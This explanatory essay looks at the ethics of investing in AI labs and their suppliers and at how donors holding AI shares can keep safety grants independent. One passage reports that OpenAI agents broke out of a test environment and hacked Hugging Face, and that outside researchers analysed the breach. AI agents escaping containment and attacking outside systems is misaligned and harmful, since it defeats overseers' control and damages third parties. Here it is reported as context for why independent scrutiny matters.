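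The cost to the lab hardly matters when the lab has plenty of cash. The $1.5 billion that Google discussed with Mechanize is less than 2% of what Google's parent company set out to raise by selling stock in June.

### The argument in reverse

If the same ethical judgment applies to labs and their suppliers, anyone who rejects Mechanize has to reject the labs too. The critic who turned down lab investments already does. People who own Anthropic shares and condemn Mechanize have a harder position to defend. Anthropic buys environments from many sellers and builds its own, so a shareholder who objects to Mechanize because it trains models to do people's jobs is objecting to something Anthropic does routinely.

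Such a shareholder can still be consistent if they think that Anthropic's safety research makes up for the harm and that a company selling only coding tasks does nothing comparable. That defence depends on Anthropic's safety record, and it would fail for a lab with a poor one. Someone who holds Anthropic only through an index fund has a different defence, since they never chose to invest in it.

An investor can also reasonably accept a supplier and reject a lab. Taking a small part of a popular funding round at Fleet probably changes very little. The same investor might refuse to join a new lab's first round, because a few early backers could decide whether that lab starts competing with the others. A company that earns all its revenue by testing labs' models for dangerous abilities may be more ethical to invest in than any lab.

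Abramovitch's argument is a problem for people who reject investing in suppliers out of hand. If their only objection is that it speeds up AI, the same objection applies to nearly every lab. They can answer the argument by giving a reason that doesn't apply equally to labs.

### Where does the chain stop?

Labs also need chips, data centres, electricity and paying customers. If owning an environment seller is wrong because the seller helps labs, the same objection might apply to owning a power company. An investor needs a rule for where to stop. It could depend on how much of a company's revenue comes from labs, what its product is for, or how easily others could replace the company and the investor's money.

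The table applies each rule to Mechanize, Fleet and Amazon, assuming the investor wants to avoid helping labs become more capable.

| Rule | Mechanize | Fleet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a company if labs provide over half its revenue | Avoid | Probably avoid now, but not at the start | Accept |
| Avoid a company if its product is mainly for making models more capable | Avoid | Avoid | Accept, because most of its products have other uses |
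| Avoid an investment if the company and the money are both hard to replace | Accept a later round, be wary of the first | Accept | Accept, because buying listed shares adds almost nothing |

*Revenue share* is easy to check but produces strange results. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between 2026 and 2036, or roughly $11 billion a year. That is about 220 times the annualized revenue of Halluminate, the nine-person environment seller. But Amazon's sales exceed $600 billion a year, so Anthropic would provide less than 2% of them. The rule would therefore allow investment in Amazon but not in Halluminate.

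The rule can also make an investor sell a company only because its mix of customers changed. According to the research firm Sacra, Fleet's first customers were large financial and insurance companies, and labs came later. Fleet's revenue in its latest quarter was about $15 million ($60 million annualized). Suppose that a year earlier insurers and banks paid it $4 million a quarter and labs paid $3 million. Labs would have accounted for 43% of its revenue, and Fleet would have passed. If the older customers still pay $4 million and labs now pay $11 million, the labs' share is 73% and an investor who follows the rule has to sell, although Fleet is making much the same product.

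A rule based on purpose deals better with testing companies. A firm that checks models for dangerous abilities may depend on labs for all its revenue, but its work isn't meant to make models more capable. The rule must also specify whose purpose counts. If it's the founders' purpose, the rule would exclude Mechanize, which openly says it wants to automate all work, but allow a rival that sells identical tasks without stating its aims. Judging a company by what customers use its product for is safer, though sellers often can't tell whether that use is testing or training.

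This rule also gives an awkward result for chips. Nvidia's processors have many uses, but labs can't train their best models without processors of that kind. An investor who judges only by purpose might accept a chipmaker whose products matter far more to AI progress than anything Mechanize has made.

*Replaceability* comes closest to measuring what an investment changes. It depends on whether others could do the company's work and whether others would have supplied the investor's money. Nvidia would be very hard to replace, but someone who buys a few of its shares from another investor hardly helps it. A small cloud company is easier to replace, but it may be unable to buy chips without a particular investor. Investors should worry most when others could not do the company's work and would not have supplied the money.

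The disadvantage is that both answers are guesses, and investors are tempted to guess that their money makes no difference. Abramovitch may be right that his investment replaced someone else's, but an investor could say the same about almost any popular company. A revenue rule leaves less room for wishful thinking. An investor could use it as a warning, looking more closely at any company that gets over half its revenue from labs instead of automatically rejecting it.

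A supplier's purpose is still a useful test for an investor who cares about taking part in a wrong as well as about the effects of investing. That investor might avoid Mechanize, even if refusing changes nothing, and accept a power company that would sell its electricity to any buyer.

Electricity usually falls outside all three rules, since labs use a small share of it and most power companies have many other customers. Investing in a gas plant that serves a single AI data centre is different, because the data centre might open late without the investment. An investment's effect on a lab generally shrinks with each step along the supply chain, though. If each step passes on a fifth of the effect, money invested three steps from a lab has less than a hundredth of the effect of money invested in the lab itself.

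Customers give money to labs directly. Someone who pays Anthropic $200 a month gives it $2,400 a year. If half of that covers the cost of running the model, $1,200 is left for other things. On the cautious estimate for listed AI shares, holding $1 million of them lets the companies raise about $6,000 more a year, so the subscription helps as much as holding $200,000 of shares. If share prices respond as strongly as Gabaix and Koijen's work suggests, the equivalent holding is $12,000 to $60,000. It would also be smaller if Anthropic were so short of computing capacity that another customer would have taken the subscriber's place. Even so, many people who would never buy AI shares probably do more for a lab by paying to use its models than they would by owning a few thousand dollars of its stock.

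## How can donors who own AI shares keep their judgement and their grants independent?

A donor who owns shares in a lab and pays for AI safety work has a conflict of interest. If the grants help pass a strict law or expose a dangerous model, the shares may fall, and the donor will have less money to give.

A donor's financial conflict of interest grows with the number of shares they own. Suppose a campaign group asks for $100,000 to support a law that would cut a lab's value by 10%, and the grant would raise the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. A donor with $9 million of the lab's shares should expect to lose $9,000 on them, which adds 9% to the cost of the grant. If the lab were Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn, who holds about $15.6 billion of its shares at the offer price, should expect to lose $15.6 million, or 156 times the grant.

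A huge stake in AI doesn't always stop a donor from backing restrictions on labs. Tallinn's priorities at the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). He is paying for $34.1 million of the $63.1 million in grants recommended in the fund's main 2026 round, and Dustin Moskovitz is paying for the rest. But nobody can know what else Tallinn would have funded without his stake.

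### What the shares could distort

Owning the shares could bias the donor's judgement, discourage grantees from criticising the lab, and make the public distrust them both.

Most of the evidence on judgement comes from people describing their own minds. In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee who holds shares couldn't recall ever thinking about the shares' value when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. The employee thought colleagues and a secure, prestigious job were much stronger influences. Others replied that people are often unaware of what sways them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. They are right, but the employee may also be right that colleagues matter more than money. If so, selling the shares would remove only the smaller part of the bias.

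Critics also draw comparisons with tobacco companies, which paid for research that delayed agreement about the harm from smoking, and with drug companies, whose money biases doctors' training towards their products. Those companies were protecting their sales, whereas Tallinn wants to restrain the labs, so the comparison applies better to grants from the labs themselves.

*Silence from grantees* is hard to detect, because a group that drops a criticism doesn't publish it. Grantees do have reason to be careful about what they say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements, which it called objectionable. The fund didn't mention anyone's shares in its explanation, but other applicants now know that public remarks can cost them money. One critic of Anthropic's influence has proposed a test of whether money from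 its staff makes people in the field timid. If it does, groups that call for binding limits on labs should grow more slowly than other safety groups over the next five years. But slower growth might instead mean that donors think those groups are less effective.

The evidence on public trust is anecdotal too. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) raised an impression that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the "Anthropic Foundation". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that it definitely isn't. Others have noticed that people often dismiss labs' warnings about extinction as attempts to attract business. In principle a warning is more believable when it goes against the speaker's financial interest, but outsiders often can't tell what a lab's interest is.

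### How much money is coming

The forecast of at least $37 billion a year in new giving comes from Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at Stripe. In May 2026 she estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees had about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. She reached $37 billion by assuming that the owners give away 10% of that each year. Berger rounded it to "$40-ish billion", which is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends but less than a tenth of all American giving. Ransohoff thought annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

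These sums change quickly because they depend on share prices. In March 2026 Transformer valued what Anthropic's founders have promised to charity at $37.8 billion. The promised shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price in November, about $150 billion when trading opened, and about $102 billion at the lowest price on the fourth day of trading. That last drop, of about $48 billion, is larger than a full year of the giving Ransohoff projected.

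About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to La Nación's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. One employee has said that the company adds three dollars for each dollar pledged by relatively early staff, on up to half of their shares, and one dollar for each dollar pledged by later staff, on up to a quarter.

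Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund that it owns outright, if stockholders approve. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. Together with the founders' and employees' pledges, that comes to roughly 20% of the company, or about $300 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. That prevents one kind of abuse, but a group that investigates Anthropic would hardly be independent if the fund paid its salaries.

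Only part of this money will go to AI safety work, and most funding for that work doesn't come from AI shares yet. Manifund's estimates for individual funders add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, though this total includes some double counting and some money for other catastrophic risks. Coefficient accounts for more than half, and most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI, accounts for about 13%.

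The total is six times the $300 million assumed in the earlier break-even calculations. That raises the harm from a dollar of lab funding from about 0.01 to 0.06 times the good from a granted dollar. Investing to give is still ahead in most of the cases considered there.

### Who pays the people who check the labs?

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in outside experts to analyse the breach. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

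Redwood depends on donors. Coefficient gave it $36.6 million in November 2025, and Manifund mentions a grant of more than $70 million over two years. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He said government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on the labs' valuations. If AI shares crash, donors will have less to spend on checking AI companies, perhaps when those companies are cutting corners to save money. For Redwood this is still mostly a prediction, because its main funder's wealth came from Facebook. But Facebook's parent, Meta, also develops AI, so any Meta shares the couple still own tie their giving to another AI company's share price.

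The danger grows if safety groups replace one large donor with many smaller ones who all own Anthropic shares. One bad quarter at Anthropic could make all the donors to a group cut back together, even if the group has 50 of them and looks well protected. Government money doesn't always solve the problem either. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million, has Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers.

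A conflict of interest can also make scrutiny too harsh. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives, and people who own Anthropic shares may gain when OpenAI, its main rival, looks careless. Nobody has shown that this influenced Redwood's work at OpenAI. But if most of Redwood's donors owned Anthropic shares, OpenAI could easily dismiss Redwood's next critical finding.

### Giving the shares to a charity outside AI

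Coefficient sometimes buys a stake in a for-profit company instead of making a grant, because some useful safety work happens at such companies. On October 22, 2026, it announced that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, will keep shares that Coefficient receives from AI and biosecurity companies, and that it will immediately donate them to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. The purpose is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent", according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in total before the end of 2027, according to Manifund.

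Transferring the shares to a charity that buys bed nets removes most of Coefficient's financial reason to go easy on AI companies. It also gives the public a simple answer to the charge that Coefficient profits from its own policy work. The charity may hope that AI companies prosper, but it has no part in AI policy.

Coefficient could still benefit indirectly. In August it gave the same charity $212 million (Coefficient Giving, 2026), and it and Good Ventures plan to provide another $2 billion for malaria in 2027 and 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). If the donated shares brought in $100 million, Coefficient could cut its own malaria grants by that amount and spend the money on something else, leaving it as well off as if it had kept the shares. It has little need to do this, since the Against Malaria Foundation says it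 has room for $4–5 billion of new funding over six years. A promise not to reduce its other grants would remove the concern.

Giving the shares away also doesn't undo the investment. If Coefficient invests $10 million in a company that sells training environments for safety, the company can spend that money whoever ends up with the shares. If the environments mainly make models more capable, Coefficient has contributed to that. Coefficient may also be slow to admit that it chose the wrong company, because its reputation is still at stake after it gives the shares away.

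The drawback is that any profits will fund malaria prevention instead of AI safety, so a donor who relies on mission hedging would lose the hedge. The malaria charity also has to find a buyer for the shares before it can use the donation to buy nets.

### Moving the shares to a nonprofit

Moskovitz and Tuna instead moved their older Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. (Longterm Wiki dates the move to November 2025, but that seems to be when Forbes estimated that the stake was worth $500 million.) Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

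After the transfer, the couple can't get richer from those shares. But as long as the vehicle holds them, a fall in Anthropic's value would leave less money for the causes the couple support, so they may still hesitate over a grant that could hurt Anthropic.

In their case the effect is probably small because they have so much other money. In late 2025 Moskovitz had about $11 billion, and Good Ventures had about another $10 billion. The $500 million stake was then a little over 2% of the total. Anthropic's valuation has at least quadrupled since then, so the stake may now be closer to 10%, and a 50% fall in its value would cost the couple about 5% of what they have to give.

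Donors more commonly do this through a *donor-advised fund*. The donor permanently gives shares to a charity, which runs an account in the donor's name. The donor then recommends grants from that account over the following years. If the charity sells the shares at once, the donor and the grants no longer depend on the lab. If it keeps them, the donor no longer owns the shares, but the money available for grants still depends on their price.

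Neither arrangement affects personal ties. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient under its earlier name, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Critics who distrust Coefficient because of such ties won't trust it more because it has given away some shares.

### Refusing money from labs and their staff

The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit that funds AI safety work mainly in Europe and Asia, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It pools money from well over a dozen donors so that no single donor dominates.

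Astralis's grantees therefore don't have to worry that criticising Anthropic will upset an Anthropic engineer who pays their salaries. This matters especially to Astralis because it is considering funding work on oversight of AI companies. The public can understand the rule without studying anybody's investments.

A ban on money from AI companies and their staff doesn't take shareholdings into account. It wouldn't exclude an early investor who owns billions of dollars of Anthropic shares but isn't an employee, yet it would exclude a junior engineer at Google DeepMind who has sold every share. A rule aimed at financial interest would require asking donors how much of their wealth is in AI companies, which is more intrusive and harder to check.

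Astralis expected to raise and deploy around $100 million in 2026, so refusing this money hasn't kept it small. The refusal may cost it more later, because much of the new money for AI safety would come from people whose donations it refuses. It may be enough for a few groups with especially sensitive jobs, such as investigating labs or drafting laws, to rely on other funding while the rest of the field accepts this money.

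### Rules for the people who choose grants

A donor with a conflict can let others choose the grants, but those people may have conflicts too. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* asks each grant investigator to keep a list of relevant financial interests and relationships, including those with close friends, romantic partners and former employers, and to update it at least once a year. Coefficient Giving's lawyers may then suggest telling the people approving the grant about a conflict, asking an independent colleague to review the grant, or removing the investigator from it.

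Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list, nor use confidential information to trade in any company. The personal investment rules cover individual shares and bets on prediction markets, but not index funds. Because the ban is on trading rather than owning, a literal reading could stop a new employee who already holds a restricted company's shares from selling them, which would preserve the conflict of interest. A funder could fix this by giving new staff a short period to sell.

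Rules like these reduce bias among staff and are inexpensive, although in a small field the person who must step aside may be the one who knows the subject best. They don't address the donor's own holdings. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 12 part-time advisers recommended the 2026 grants, but Tallinn and Moskovitz could still decline to fund a recommended grant.

*Disclosure* is even easier. Transformer disclosed in its article on Anthropic employees' donations that Coefficient is its main funder. Readers can then decide how much to trust the article, but they can't tell how it would have differed if someone else had funded it.

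### Pledges, and refusing the shares

Anthropic employees who make a legally binding pledge can't later decide to keep that money, so they have less personal reason to protect the share price. The charities they support have more reason to care about it, especially when the company matches the pledge. If an early employee pledges $1 million of shares and Anthropic adds $3 million of its own, a 50% fall costs the charities $2 million, compared with $500,000 without the match. Donors also still have a conflict of interest over any shares they keep. Each Anthropic founder would still have about $4 billion at the offer price after giving away 80%.

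Some critics think that staff who judge whether models are dangerous shouldn't accept shares at all. One researcher who left Coefficient for Anthropic took this view seriously but planned to accept them. He believes that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a safety decision could cost shareholders a lot of money. But he wanted the freedom and security the shares could give him, and the donations they could fund. His precaution was to keep his spending low enough that he would be comfortable if he left the company or its shares collapsed. He said he might give up the shares later.

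That would help him resign over a bad decision, but it wouldn't reassure an outsider who can't see his bank account. Refusing the shares would be easier to verify. But if only safety staff refused them, they would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable, and some would change jobs. A lab could avoid this by paying them the value of the shares in cash, which would cost it more now but spare it awkward questions about their judgement.

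### What a 50% fall does to a donor's grants

A hypothetical donor has $10 million, 90% of it in one lab's shares, and plans to give AI safety groups $1 million a year for ten years. The table ignores tax and investment returns. In the staged plan, the donor sells a third of the shares now and intends to sell the rest over two years, but the price changes before the second sale.

| What happens to the $9 million of shares | Left for grants after a 50% fall | Years of grants at $1 million | Left if the shares double instead | Loss if a new law cuts the lab's value by 10% |
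|---|---|---|---|---|
| The donor keeps them all | $5.5 million | 5.5 | $19 million | $900,000 |
| The donor sells in stages | $7 million | 7 | $16 million | $600,000 |
| A donor-advised fund receives them and sells at once | $10 million | 10 | $10 million | None |
| A donor-advised fund receives them and keeps them | $5.5 million | 5.5 | $19 million | $900,000 |
| A malaria charity receives them | $1 million | 1 | $1 million | None |

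If the donor who kept all the shares wants to go on giving for ten years after the fall, the annual grants have to drop to $550,000. A safety group that relied on the full $1 million would have to lay people off. A donor who sold in stages could give $700,000 a year, and a fund that sold at once would not have to change its grants.

Donating the shares to an unrelated charity, as Coefficient does, removes the conflict just as well but leaves only one year of safety grants. It suits a funder with billions of dollars elsewhere. Someone whose wealth is nearly all in one lab would do better to use a donor-advised fund and ask it to sell the shares.

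Staged selling also means paying tax, perhaps $700,000 on the first $3 million for an American who acquired the shares for almost nothing. A donor who gives the shares to the fund avoids the tax and loses only the chance of a larger gain. That chance can be valuable, and a donor who expects the shares to double might reasonably keep a third of them. But the same expectation gives that donor a reason to see the lab's critics as mistaken.

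Anthropic employees who can't yet sell or donate their shares can lower the risk to grantees by promising no more than they could afford after a large fall in the share price. Donors who can already sell could pay for several years of work at once. A safety group with $3 million in the bank could then publish a damaging report about the lab in the first year of its grant without wondering whether the donor will pay for the second. But the donor would find it much harder to withdraw funding from work that turned out badly.
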